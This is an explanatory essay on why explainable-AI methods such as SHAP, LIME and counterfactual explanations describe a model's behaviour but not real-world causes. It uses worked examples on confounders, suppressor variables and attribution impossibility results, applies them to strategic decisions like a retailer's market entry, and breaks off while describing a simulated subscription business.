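# Limits of explainable AI for causal reasoning in strategic decisions

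## What AI explanations show and what a strategic decision needs to know

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field that develops methods meant to make a model's behaviour understandable to people. A model is a program that turns inputs into an output, such as a forecast, score or recommendation, using numbers that a training procedure has fitted to past data. A large model has millions or billions of these numbers, so nobody can follow its calculation by reading it. XAI methods give a shorter account, such as which inputs counted most. Causal reasoning is about what happens when somebody changes something in the world. People who act on a model's output need both, and can easily mistake one for the other.

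Suppose a furniture retailer is deciding whether to open stores in a country where it has never traded. An analyst trains a model on forty earlier market entries, some by the retailer and some by its competitors. The model forecasts a healthy profit in the new country and recommends entry. The board asks why, and an XAI tool shows that the number of online orders people in the country already place contributed most to the forecast.

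That explains why the model produced this forecast. The board also has to know what will happen if it opens the stores, and the tool does not show this. Online orders and profits may have risen together in the past because rising household incomes increased both. If so, a board that took the explanation to mean that more online orders would raise profit, and offered discounts to get them before the opening, would improve the forecast but not the profit.

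### The kinds of explanation

Most XAI tools produce post-hoc explanations, meaning they use a separate procedure to explain a trained model's output. The most common type is feature attribution, which scores each input's contribution to an output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe it as the narrow problem of splitting one prediction into a contribution from each input.

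SHAP, a widely used attribution method, averages an input's contribution over combinations of the other inputs. For example, suppose the model forecasts a profit of 10 million euros for an average country. Changing only online orders to the new country's figure raises the forecast to 16 million, changing only household income raises it to 12 million, and changing both raises it to 20 million. Online orders add 6 million if their figure is changed first and 8 million if it is changed after income, so their score is 7 million. Income adds 2 or 4 million, so its score is 3 million. The scores sum to 10 million, the difference between the forecasts for the new country and the average one. Somebody has to choose what the "average country" is, and a different reference point can give different scores.

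LIME explains a model's output without examining the model's internals. It generates many slightly altered versions of one case, records the model's output for each, fits a simple model around that case and reads off the simple model's weights. For images, attribution is usually shown as a heat map that colours the regions with the most influence on the output.

A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the model's output. For example, the recommendation would have been to stay out if there had been 20 per cent fewer online orders. Carloni, Berti and Colantonio (2023), in *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence*, define it as the smallest input change that alters a classifier's prediction. They also warn that the name is confusing because "counterfactual" has a separate, older meaning in the study of causes.

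An interpretable model is simple enough for people to read its rules or weights directly, so it needs no separate explainer. Examples include a short decision tree and a points system with six entries.

Language models added another kind of explanation. When asked for a recommendation, a model can write out a chain of reasons before or after its answer. These reasons look like an analyst's memo, but the model generates them the same way it generates the rest of its text. Whether they match the computation behind the answer has to be tested.

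Researchers also look inside a model for patterns of activity that correspond to a concept, then suppress or amplify those patterns and observe how the output changes. These experiments support causal conclusions, but only about the model itself.

### From DARPA's programme to European law

Some AI systems could explain their conclusions before opaque models made explanation urgent. MYCIN, a 1970s research system for diagnosing bloodstream infections, could list the hand-written rules behind a diagnosis. Such systems proved too brittle for real-world complexity, and the methods that overtook them learned internal representations that people could not easily interpret. Carloni and colleagues trace the term XAI to a 2004 publication, but it became popular only after DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, took it up.

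DARPA announced its programme in 2016 and launched it in May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe eleven teams that built explainable systems and another that worked on the psychology of explanation. The teams followed three strategies. Some modified deep neural networks to learn features a person can recognise. Others trained more structured models, including causal ones. The third strategy, which includes LIME, was to treat any finished model as a black box and infer a simpler approximation from its behaviour.

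Gunning and Aha also list questions that a user should be able to ask such a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "When can I trust you?" Every question on their list is about the system. The programme's definition of explainable AI does involve prediction, but only in conveying how the system itself will behave in the future.

Even the most explicitly causal project in the portfolio had this focus. A team led by Charles River Analytics added and removed concepts that a person would recognise, measured the effect on a model's output, and built a causal model from the results. If applied to a bank's credit software, this method could show what causes the software to refuse a loan, but not what causes borrowers to default.

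By the time the programme ended in 2021, its vocabulary had spread well beyond defence. In their survey of the literature up to the end of 2024, Sarpong and Commey call feature attribution one of the dominant interfaces between complex models and their users. They count SHAP, LIME and the heat-map method Grad-CAM among its main forms. Written reasoning and the study of models' internal parts became more common with language models. Explainable AI is widely used, but researchers in 2026 dispute the field's future, and experiments have found that people over-rely on the explanations they receive.

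European law requires explanations for some automated decisions. In *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had turned away after an automated credit check. It held that such a person is entitled to an explanation that lets them understand and challenge the decision. According to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations*, handing over an algorithm is not enough, but it may be appropriate to tell the person how different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

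The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rest on the output of a high-risk system, which applies from 2 August 2026 according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as employment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, but did not change Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* includes the rules for classifying a system as high-risk among those postponed, so it is doubtful that anyone can make much use of the right before December 2027. The court's ruling rests on data protection law, which the postponement does not affect.

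These duties protect people who are subject to someone else's decisions. They do not cover a board that is considering a new market, and even an explanation that satisfied the court would only describe how a decision was made.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

Judea Pearl, the computer scientist whose theory of causation is the best known in AI, sorts causal questions into three levels, which help identify exactly what such an account leaves out. Carloni and colleagues illustrate them with an apartment. Association concerns what someone sees, such as how likely the apartment is to be warm if I see that the heating is on. Intervention concerns what someone does, such as how likely the apartment is to get warm if I turn the heating on. A counterfactual concerns how something that has already happened would have gone otherwise, such as whether the apartment would have been warm if I had kept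 the heating off.

The notation distinguishes the first two. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where X occurred. P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when someone makes X occur, regardless of whether it would have occurred anyway. A causal effect is the change in an outcome that results from setting a variable to a different value, so it is a comparison of P(Y | do(X)) at two values of X.

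An example with invented figures shows how much the two can differ. On each of 100 days, half of them mild and half cold, a neighbour notes whether the heating was on and whether the apartment was warm.

| | Heating on | Heating off |
|---|---|---|
| Mild days | 10 of 10 warm | 36 of 40 warm |
| Cold days | 24 of 40 warm | 1 of 10 warm |
| All days | 34 of 50 warm (68%) | 37 of 50 warm (74%) |

In the bottom row, the apartment is warm more often when the heating is off. This happens because cold weather chills the rooms and also makes the tenant turn on the heating. Weather is a confounder, a variable that influences both a supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them correlated.

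To find the causal effect, the neighbour can compare heated and unheated days within each kind of weather and then average the results according to how common each kind of weather is. With Z for the weather, the formula is

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) · P(Z = z), summed over the values z.

Turning the heating on gives a ½ · 100% + ½ · 60% = 80% chance of a warm apartment. Keeping it off gives ½ · 90% + ½ · 10% = 50%. So the heating raises the chance by 30 percentage points, although the raw comparison showed a drop of 6. That comparison was wrong because it weighted each kind of weather by how often it occurred with the heating on or off, and most heated days were cold.

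The correction works only if there are no confounders other than weather. Carloni and colleagues list the absence of unmeasured confounders among the assumptions that are hard to verify in practice. An experiment avoids this problem. If a coin toss decides whether the heating goes on, the weather cannot influence the decision.

Counterfactual questions require still more information. Suppose the heating was on one cold day and the apartment was warm, and we want to know the probability that it would have been warm without heating. On cold days the apartment is warm 60 per cent of the time with heating and 10 per cent without. The 10 per cent of cold days that would be warm without heating might all be among the 60 per cent that would be warm with it, or none of them might be, so the probability could be anywhere from zero to one in six. If we also know that heating never makes a room colder,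 the probability is one in six. That is knowledge of the mechanism, and adding more days to the table would not provide it.

Pearl places conventional classification and regression models on the level of association. A model trained on the neighbour's records without the weather column will predict a lower chance of warmth when the heating is on, because the heating runs mostly on cold days. SHAP will then give the heating a negative score. That score correctly describes the model, but a tenant who turned off the heating because of it would make the home colder.

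Sarpong and Commey point out that most attribution methods compute associational quantities, which become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies rarely state those assumptions and even more rarely satisfy them. They define a causal feature effect as the change in the prediction when somebody intervenes on an input. Even if an XAI method measured that effect perfectly, the retailer would still not know the effect of the same intervention on profit.

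Some decisions do not require knowledge of causes of this kind. Prediction is enough when the action does not affect the quantity being forecast and its other consequences are familiar. For example, a café owner can bring the tables in on a forecast of rain without knowing what causes rain, because moving the tables does not affect the weather and everyone knows what rain does to tables. Opening a chain of stores does not meet the first condition, because it changes what the retailer's model forecasts.

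An associational explanation can still be useful to someone who wants causes. Carloni and colleagues found three positions in the 51 publications they reviewed. Some researchers treat the lack of causality as a basic fault of XAI. Some use XAI to pick out hypotheses worth testing by experiment. Others would start from causal tools or a causal model and build the explanation on that. The reviewers prefer this third position, but the second is the most practical for the retailer, because a high score for online orders is a decent reason to test whether orders matter. Its usefulness depends on whether anyone can run the experiment, which is often difficult with strategic decisions.

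### What makes a decision strategic

In *Strategic Decisions*, Wu, Ramamohanarao and colleagues (2022) count at least 81 terms that people group under "strategic". They distinguish strategic decisions, which are "decisive, pivotal, and often irreversible", from tactical and operational ones, which are short-term and isolated. For judging evidence, it is useful to define a strategic decision slightly more fully, as a consequential, hard-to-reverse choice with few comparable precedents, to which other actors may respond. The retailer also makes thousands of operational decisions, such as how many chairs to send to a given warehouse. Comparing the two kinds of decision shows why an explanation is less useful to the board than to the warehouse manager.

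The warehouse model learns from years of daily orders, while the market-entry model has only forty cases, which differ in decade, country and product range. With so few cases, chance alone produces patterns. If the analyst tries a hundred inputs that have nothing to do with profit, about five will still pass the usual 5 per cent test of statistical significance. An attribution method will score whichever of these the model picked up, and the score won't show that the pattern arose by chance.

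Feedback on strategic decisions also comes late. If the retailer stocks too few chairs, customers complain within a week and it corrects the mistake the week after. It may take five years to see whether a market entry has succeeded, and by then the managers who chose it have often changed jobs. The retailer will also never observe what it would have earned by staying out, so even the final accounts cannot show how much the entry changed its earnings.

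Other actors may also react to a strategic decision. When a new chain arrives, competitors may cut their prices, landlords may raise rents, and a government may act to protect local carpenters. An estimate of the effect of entry based on past cases includes the reactions of past rivals. Rivals who watched those entries may have learned from them and may react differently to the next one, which would help make the old estimate obsolete.

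Finally, much of what matters is not in the data. A director may know that a supplier is close to bankruptcy or that a minister has promised a new tariff, but the model has no column for either. Feature attribution tends to hide such gaps. In methods such as SHAP, the scores for the model's inputs add up to the full difference between the forecast and the reference point, so the chart looks complete even when important factors are missing.

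These features vary in degree. An oil company that drills dozens of wells a year has close to a proper sample, while a government deciding whether to go to war has almost none. Wu and colleagues are hopeful about using AI for such choices but concede that inadequate models still leave a substantial gap.

### Four inferences from an explanation to a decision

The board has to make four inferences to treat the score for online orders as a reason to open the stores, and each inference needs a different kind of evidence.

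The board infers from the explanation that the model's forecast depended on online orders. Researchers use the term "faithfulness" for how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. There is reason to doubt this inference, because different methods often explain the same prediction differently. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5, where 1 would mean that two methods ranked the inputs in the same order. An interpretable model removes the need for this inference but not for the other three.

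The board infers from the model that orders and profits really did go together across markets, and that the pattern is not an accident of the forty cases. This inference can also fail because of leakage, which means that the model's training or test data include information that would not be available when making a real prediction. If the analyst's order figures for past entries date from after the stores opened, for example, they partly record the success they are supposed to forecast. Testing the model on new cases and checking how the analyst assembled the data can expose both problems, but another attribution chart cannot.

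The board moves from pattern to cause when it infers that more orders, or whatever the orders stand for, would increase profit. This inference would fail if rising household incomes drove both orders and profit. It would also fail if profit depended on the unrecorded reasons why the managers behind the forty entries presumably chose countries they already liked. Evidence for the causal claim has to come from an experiment or from a comparison that measures the confounders, as with the weather.

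The board infers that what held in past cases in other countries will hold in this one, now, with these competitors. Even an effect that was real in those countries may not occur in this one. For example, most of the online orders might come from a single hotel chain that is furnishing its rooms and will never buy from a store.

A director who is 80 per cent confident of each of the four inferences, given that the earlier ones hold, should be only about 41 per cent confident that all four hold (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The entry might still pay off for other reasons, but the explanation would not have been a good reason to expect that.

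Evidence can also enter at a later step, independently of the explanation. If the retailer opens trial stores in a few randomly chosen cities, it learns something about the effect of opening stores even if nobody finds out why the model recommended them. The retailer must still judge whether past results apply to the present decision, because competitors who ignored a few trial stores may fight a national chain.

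## What mathematics shows about explanations and causes

A board can misread an explanation even if the software is perfect and the data are unlimited. Small invented examples show why, because every relationship in them is known and readers can compare a variable's true effect with its score in the explanation.

### A correct score for a variable with no effect

Suppose a furniture retailer operates in many cities, each with an unmeasured demand for furniture, D. Managers sense where demand is high and open more stores there. The number of stores they open is S = D + e, where e covers everything else that affects the number, such as which sites are available. Revenue is Y = 2D. It depends only on demand because customers at the new stores would otherwise have ordered online.

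Each quantity is a difference from its average, so a city at 0 is average. D and e are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.

An analyst who has figures for S and Y, but not for D, fits the straight line that best predicts revenue from store openings. Its slope is the covariance of the two variables (how far they move together) divided by the variance of S:

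slope = Cov(D + e, 2D) / Var(D + e) = 2 / (1 + 1) = 1

The model therefore predicts that revenue equals S. For a city with S = 3, it predicts revenue 3 above average, and a feature attribution method that uses the average city as its reference point gives store openings a score of +3. That score is entirely faithful to the model, but opening stores has no causal effect on revenue. If head office orders three extra stores in a city chosen at random, demand there stays the same and so does revenue. The average of Y is 3 among cities where S happens to be 3, but 0 under do(S = 3).

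Openings are real evidence of demand, and using them cuts the variance of the model's prediction error from 4 to 2. The model would predict equally well in new cities if managers kept choosing them in the same way, so testing it there would not reveal the problem. More data would only bring the estimated slope closer to 1.

If the analyst has exact figures for demand, D, the best model is Y = 2D and store openings get a score of zero. With only a rough indicator of demand, M = D + u, where u is independent noise with variance 1, the best prediction is ⅔S + ⅔M, and S = 3 still gets a score of +2. An imperfect measure of the confounder therefore reduces the misleading score but does not eliminate it.

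In a second hypothetical world, stores do create revenue. S still has variance 2, but Y = S + v, where v is independent normal noise with variance 2. As in the first world, Y has variance 4 and its covariance with S is 2. The means, variances and covariance fully determine a joint normal distribution, so both worlds produce the same distribution of data, the same model and the same explanation, even though an extra store adds 1 to revenue in the second world and nothing in the first.

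Therefore, no method that works only from the model and its data can tell the board which world it is in. This holds for SHAP, LIME and any future method of this kind. The board would need outside information, such as an experiment or reliable knowledge of how managers chose the cities.

### A high score for an input unrelated to the outcome

Store openings were at least correlated with revenue, but an attribution method can also give its highest score to an input that has no relationship with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) shows this with the equation X1 = Y − X2, where X2 is independent of Y.

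For example, suppose a furniture retailer records X1 orders in a country and loses X2 orders to a delivery strike. Recorded orders equal demand, Y, minus the lost orders. A model can therefore recover demand exactly by adding the lost orders back (Y = X1 + X2), even though strikes are unrelated to how much furniture people want.

If a country's demand is 1 above average and its strike losses are 5 above average, its recorded orders are 4 below average. With a baseline of zero, recorded orders get a score of −4 and strike losses get +5, which add up to the forecast of 1. On a chart, strike losses would look like the main reason to expect strong demand. A director might conclude that countries with frequent strikes are promising markets.

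Strike losses are a suppressor variable here, which means they are unrelated to the outcome but improve prediction by removing noise from another input. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure rises with age, a model may need a patient's age to determine whether a reading is high, and an attribution method will then assign importance to age.

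Counterfactual explanations have the same problem. The smallest change that raises the forecast from 1 to 2 adds half a unit to recorded orders and half a unit to strike losses, but it would be absurd to advise a retailer to increase its strike losses.

An interpretable model would not help either, since X1 + X2 is about as simple as a model can be, and both of its weights are 1. The usual faithfulness check, which is to remove an input and see whether the model gets worse, would not help either. If the analyst sets X2 to zero, the forecast is wrong by the full amount of the strike losses, so the check confirms that X2 is important to the model, though not for the reason most readers would assume.

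Haufe and colleagues propose a requirement called the statistical association property, which a method meets if any input it gives a non-zero score is statistically associated with the outcome. They list popular methods that lack this property, including SHAP, LIME, counterfactual explanations, permutation importance (which shuffles an input's values and measures the loss of accuracy) and integrated gradients (which adds up the model's slopes along the path from a reference point to the case).

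Most of these results come from *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), which derives a formula for each method's score in a problem with two inputs and correlated noise. The suppressor's weight in the best model can be more than twice that of the informative input, so looking only at the top-ranked inputs does not rule out suppressors. A few methods give the suppressor a score of exactly zero. One of them, Pattern, uses the covariance between each input and the model's output. In the strike example, the output equals demand, which is independent of strike losses, so strike losses get a score of zero.

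Wilming and colleagues attribute this success to using statistics from the training data as well as the model. But association is a much weaker requirement than causation. In the store openings example, Pattern would still give S a non-zero score, because openings and revenue are associated.

### Why scores may not even reveal how the model behaves

Both examples used linear models, for which attribution scores describe the model correctly. With more flexible models, such as neural networks, a user may not even be able to tell from a score whether raising an input would raise the forecast. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved this for every attribution method that has two properties.

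- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a baseline, which may be the training data or a single reference case.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would have had if its own function were the whole model.

SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. These properties make the score depend on how the model behaves far from the case the user is asking about, even though they sound like guarantees of quality.

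Two models forecast profit from online orders alone. Orders are 0 in the new country and −10 in the reference country. Both models follow straight lines between the points in this table.

| Online orders | Forecast of model A | Forecast of model B |
|---|---|---|
| −10 (reference country) | −3 | −3 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0 (new country) | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

By completeness, the score for online orders is 0 − (−3) = +3 in both models. Yet a few more orders in the new country would raise model A's forecast and lower model B's, so nobody can tell from the +3 which model the retailer has. Conversely, changing model A's forecast for the reference country to −8 would raise the score to +8 without changing how the model behaves near the new country.

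Bilodeau and colleagues turn this into a general result by treating the user as someone who is testing a hypothesis. The user wants to know which of two ways the model behaves when one input moves a little, for example whether the forecast rises or falls. They see only the attribution scores and then decide, perhaps with the help of a coin toss. Let "rises" be the starting hypothesis. Specificity is the probability that the user keeps it when the forecast does rise. Sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the forecast falls. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all models that behave in the given way. The theorem is that

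specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin achieves ½ for each, and someone who always answers "falls" achieves 0 and 1. Someone who uses the scores is not guaranteed to do better.

The theorem needs two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary around its current value, and the baseline must include some values outside the range in question. Second, the set of possible models must include one that has the chosen behaviour near the case and is a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models don't.

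Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to think that the models behind the worst-case result aren't rare. First, they prove that for a very simple family of curved models with one input, the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the model's response at least a quarter of the time. Second, they trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then compared what the scores implied with what the networks did when an input changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of these experiments. Simpler methods based only on the model's behavior near the case, including LIME, sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but not on the images.

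These experiments are a hard test for SHAP, because they mostly concerned changes within 10 per cent of an input's range, whereas a SHAP score compares the case with a baseline that may be far away. The score is still a legitimate way to divide up the difference between a forecast and the average one, but people use it to judge how changing an input would affect the forecast. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values (the quantities that SHAP estimates) to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the survival results, a conclusion that does not follow from those values.

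The remedy is surprisingly simple, because the theorem restricts only people who rely on the scores. Anyone who can run the model can change the input and look at the new output. For the two models in the table, a single query at orders of 1 settles the matter. More generally, suppose a user wants to find out whether a model responds to an input at all. They try n random values and conclude that it does if any output moves by more than a chosen amount ε. If the model's slope never exceeds L and the values lie within a distance δ of the current one, this test never raises a false alarm, and its sensitivity is

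1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

If the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 22 queries give a sensitivity of 90 per cent. The number of queries needed rises steeply when several inputs may change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for an example with ten such inputs.

All of this concerns the model's behaviour, not the world's. In the store openings example, an analyst could query the model a million times and find each time that one more opening raises the forecast by 1. That answer would be perfectly reliable about the model, but opening another store would still have no effect on actual revenue.

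### When changing an input in the model does reveal a cause

There are conditions under which such queries do track real causes. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, consider inputs that are either present or absent. They switch one input from absent to present, leave the others as they are, and average the change in the model's prediction over the data. They prove that this average differs from zero exactly when the input is a direct cause of the outcome, provided that

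- the data include every relevant variable;
- no input is a consequence of the outcome;
- the model reproduces the probabilities in the data exactly;
- variables are independent in the data only where the causal structure makes them so, and not because two effects happen to cancel out.

An analyst can often satisfy the second condition by leaving out everything recorded after the event. The first is much harder to satisfy for a strategic decision. The store-opening example violates it because demand is missing from the data.

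Cheng and colleagues also study what happens when a direct cause is missing but the data contain a stand-in for it. The average change is then non-zero for the stand-in as well. They consider the stand-in a suitable substitute for the missing cause when explaining a model, which is reasonable for an expert checking whether the model makes sense. But it doesn't help a board decide what to change. For example, store openings may stand in for demand, but opening more stores does not create demand. If the data contain neither a stand-in for the missing cause nor anything that causes it, Cheng and colleagues conclude that no causal interpretation is possible.

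Their analysis also covers suppressors, which are inputs that affect only the stand-in and have nothing to do with the outcome. A suppressor can show a non-zero average change, but a simple test of whether it is independent of the outcome exposes the error. As the two identical datasets showed, no comparable test on the same data would expose the error with store openings.

### Which question each version of SHAP answers

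A direct cause has some effect that does not pass through the other inputs. The distinction between direct and indirect causes matters when inputs are correlated. Suppose each extra unit of advertising brings in one extra online order, and a model forecasts revenue from online orders alone, although its data also include advertising. In one country, advertising and online orders are both 2 above average, so the forecast is also 2 above average. Whether advertising gets any credit for that increase depends on the version of SHAP.

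SHAP averages over the orders in which it can reveal the inputs. It has to fill in values for inputs it has not yet revealed, and there are three main ways to do so.

The marginal version draws the missing values from the whole dataset, as if the inputs were independent. Revealing advertising then doesn't change the estimate of orders, so the forecast stays the same, and advertising gets 0 while orders get 2. This version shows which inputs the model's formula responds to, which developers usually want to know. But it can feed the model combinations that never occur, such as heavy advertising with average orders, and a flexible model's forecasts for such cases may be meaningless.

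The conditional version draws the missing values from cases with similar values for the inputs already revealed. If advertising is 2 above average, so are orders. Revealing advertising therefore moves the forecast by 2 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, and each input gets a score of 1. The score measures how much someone learns about the forecast from each value. The obvious objection is that advertising gets a score even though the model does not use it.

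The causal version uses Pearl's do-operator to fill in the values that the missing inputs would take if somebody set the revealed ones. Setting advertising to 2 raises orders to 2, so each input again gets a score of 1. But suppose managers instead set the advertising budget according to orders. Then setting the budget leaves orders unchanged, and advertising gets 0. The conditional version would still give it 1, because it ignores the direction of influence. A related variant counts only the sequences in which causes come before their effects. If advertising drives orders, that variant gives all the credit to advertising.

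According to Wilming and colleagues, the researchers who introduced SHAP proposed the conditional version but approximated it with the marginal one to save computation, and others later developed ways to estimate the conditional one. Janzing and colleagues argued in 2020 that the marginal version is the right one and the conditional one is flawed. The versions measure different things, which helps explain the disagreement. The causal version measures how the forecast would respond to an action, which sounds closest to what a board needs, but someone must first supply the causal relationships between the inputs.

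None of them solves the problem of suppressors. This table gives the scores for advertising (when it drives orders) and for strike losses in the earlier example, assuming that demand and strike losses are normally distributed with equal variance.

| Version of SHAP | Advertising, which the model ignores | Strike losses, which are unrelated to demand |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 5 |
| Conditional | 1 | 1.5 |
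| Causal | 1 | 2.5 |

Even the causal version of SHAP gives strike losses a positive score. A bigger strike alone would not change the forecast, because recorded orders would fall by the same amount. The score is positive because SHAP also counts the sequence in which recorded orders come first, and with recorded orders fixed at −4, high strike losses raise the forecast.

All three versions give +3 for the model whose only input is store openings, because there are no other inputs to fill in. Even causal SHAP measures an action's effect on the forecast, not on revenue.

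### The dispute over the field's future

Researchers who accept most of this mathematics disagree about what the field should do next. In three proposals from 2026, Haufe and colleagues want to make explanations precise, Karimi wants to base them on causal models, and a third group wants to stop offering them to most users. The groups overlap, since Haufe and Karimi are both among the third proposal's 49 authors.

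#### Defining the problem first

Haufe and colleagues complain that developers usually invent an algorithm and then look for uses for it. The algorithm becomes the definition of importance, so nobody can tell when its output is wrong. They want developers to start from what a particular user needs to know, state it as a formal problem, design a method that solves it, and test it by proof and on data with known answers.

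Stating a problem formally can be useful even when the result is discouraging. Haufe and colleagues describe earlier work by Karimi and co-authors on algorithmic recourse, which means advising people how to change a model's decision about them. By stating the problem formally, Karimi and co-authors showed that solving it in general requires perfect knowledge of the causal relationships, which observational data cannot provide. They then developed methods for cases where people know only some of those relationships.

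The statistical association property is a precise definition, but the wrong one. Suppose a retailer has equal numbers of large and small stores in suburbs and in city centres. Large suburban stores and small central stores make a profit, and the others lose money. Half of the large stores and half of the small ones are profitable, so size alone has no association with profit, and the same is true of location. Yet both are causes, because changing a store's size or location would change the result. SHAP would sensibly divide the credit between them, which would violate the property.

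Such exact balance is rare in real data. But Haufe and colleagues say that one purpose of XAI is to find factors that matter only in combination, and they call the property necessary for serving XAI's purposes. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of importance applies to one input at a time and that interactions need further work. Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can formally prove that a formal definition captures what the user meant, and they recommend that developers and users work it out together.

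I still think this is the most useful of the three proposals for a board, because it takes little effort to check which question a chart answers before relying on it.

#### Building on causal models

In *Position*, Karimi (2026) argues that explainable AI is causality in disguise. He sorts the questions people ask of explainable AI into six kinds: two about the data, two about how the model works, and two about why it made a decision and what would have changed it. He claims that the true causal model is necessary and sufficient for answering all six. A causal model here is a set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes, together with the probabilities of the outside influences.

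Such equations are sufficient because they determine the answer to any question on Pearl's three levels. To answer questions about how an AI system works, the causal model must include the system itself. A board with perfect knowledge of the furniture market would still not know what a badly trained AI model does with its inputs.

The argument for necessity is weaker than it sounds. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model exactly, and he assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. A wrong model must therefore fail on at least one question, but the assumption already contains nearly all of that conclusion. Karimi replies that the result is not a tautology because it sets an ideal for the field to approximate, just as statisticians measure real classifiers against the best possible one.

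More importantly, "at least one of the six" may not be the one that matters to a decision-maker. A retailer that opens trial stores in randomly chosen cities can estimate their average effect on revenue without knowing the equations for demand, advertising or anything else. Many causal models would imply the same effect but differ on the rest. Answering every causal question would require the true model, but a board usually needs answers to only a few.

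Karimi acknowledges that methods that infer causal structure from data often assume no hidden common causes, need samples that grow exponentially with the number of variables, and may still leave several structures that fit equally well. He accepts that he is replacing one hard problem with another, and that explanations based on correlation may be enough for detecting patterns, biases or anomalies. For high-stakes decisions, he recommends approximate causal models that people improve as they learn more. This advice is sensible, but an approximate model that leaves out demand would repeat the error with store openings, and calling the model causal would make the error more convincing.

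#### Verification instead of explanation

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest, proposing to stop giving end users post-hoc explanations of complex models, whether those users are laypeople or experts in other fields. Instead, qualified experts would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, and users would rely on their certification. The paper compares this with the painkiller acetaminophen, which doctors have prescribed safely for decades although nobody fully understands how it works.

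They argue in part that XAI by default explains the model and not the world, and the examples in this section support that point.

They also make a less persuasive logical argument against post-hoc explanation. If an explanation matched the model completely, they reason, the model would no longer be opaque and would need no separate explanation. If it matched only partly, someone would have to explain how the two are related, then explain that explanation, and so on without end. But a partial explanation can be useful without further explanation. Users can check it by querying the model, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, just as people can check a city map by walking around, even though it leaves out most of the city.

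The proposal has a more serious problem with strategic decisions. Researchers tested acetaminophen in clinical trials by comparing patients who received the drug with patients who did not. A retailer entering a new country has few comparable cases to test a forecast against, and waits years for the result. Verification works best for repeated decisions with quick feedback, and boards need the least help with those.

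Checking forecasts against outcomes also doesn't establish whether a model has the causes right. The model that predicts revenue from store openings would pass a test on cities that managers had chosen in the usual way. It would fail once head office used it to decide where to open stores, because openings would then stop being evidence of demand. A certificate based on the earlier test would be misleading. Clinical trials avoid this problem because they are experiments, so the comparison with medicine supports verifying models by experiment rather than by track record.

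Explanations can also reveal some faults that accuracy tests miss. Haufe and colleagues mention that researchers have used XAI methods to help discover that an image classifier relied on a watermark. If the test images carry the same watermark, such a classifier scores well and the fault goes unnoticed. Afroogh and colleagues accept that explanations help developers debug models, and their plan still includes technical study of models. They object to giving end users the same output as a reason for trust.

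Those two uses are harder to separate than the proposal suggests. A director without technical training can still object to a forecast after seeing that it relies on order figures from after the stores opened. A customer whom a company has refused may also have a legal right to reasons for that particular decision, and a certificate of good average performance would not satisfy that right.

Explanations can still be useful for debugging despite most of the mathematical results above, because they only need to suggest where to look. A developer who sees a high score for strike losses does not have to believe that strikes cause demand, or even that the score is accurate. They only have to inspect the column and query the model to find out what it is doing, so a misleading score wastes just a few hours.

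## Tests in which the right answer is known

Mathematical results show that explanations can mislead, but they do not measure how large the errors are with ordinary models and thousands of rows of data. To measure the errors, researchers need to know the right answer, which real data almost never contain. A company cannot observe the true effect of its discounts, because it would have to know what the same customers would have done at a different price.

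Researchers can check an explanation against a known answer by writing a program that generates the data, so that every cause is in the code, or by planting a false cue in real data and training a model to rely on it. The usual faithfulness check, which removes an input and measures how the model's output changes, tests the explanation only against the model.

In *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023) built artificial images by adding together a signal, a distractor and random noise. The signal is a pattern that differs between two classes of image. The distractor acts as a suppressor variable, like the strike losses in the earlier example. An explanation is correct if it highlights only pixels that belong to the signal. The team tested SHAP, LIME and many other methods on simple linear models, and most failed to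 distinguish the signal from the suppressor variables.

### A simulated subscription business

The best-known business example comes from SHAP's documentation. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, simulates a company that wants to know which customers will renew a subscription. Scott Lundberg, one of the five authors, helped create SHAP.

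Their program generates 10,000 customers. The company cannot observe how much each customer needs the product. Customers who need it more use it more, so they run into more bugs, and they are also more likely to report the bugs they find. Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem to need the product less. The company spends more on advertising to heavy users and to customers who upgraded recently.

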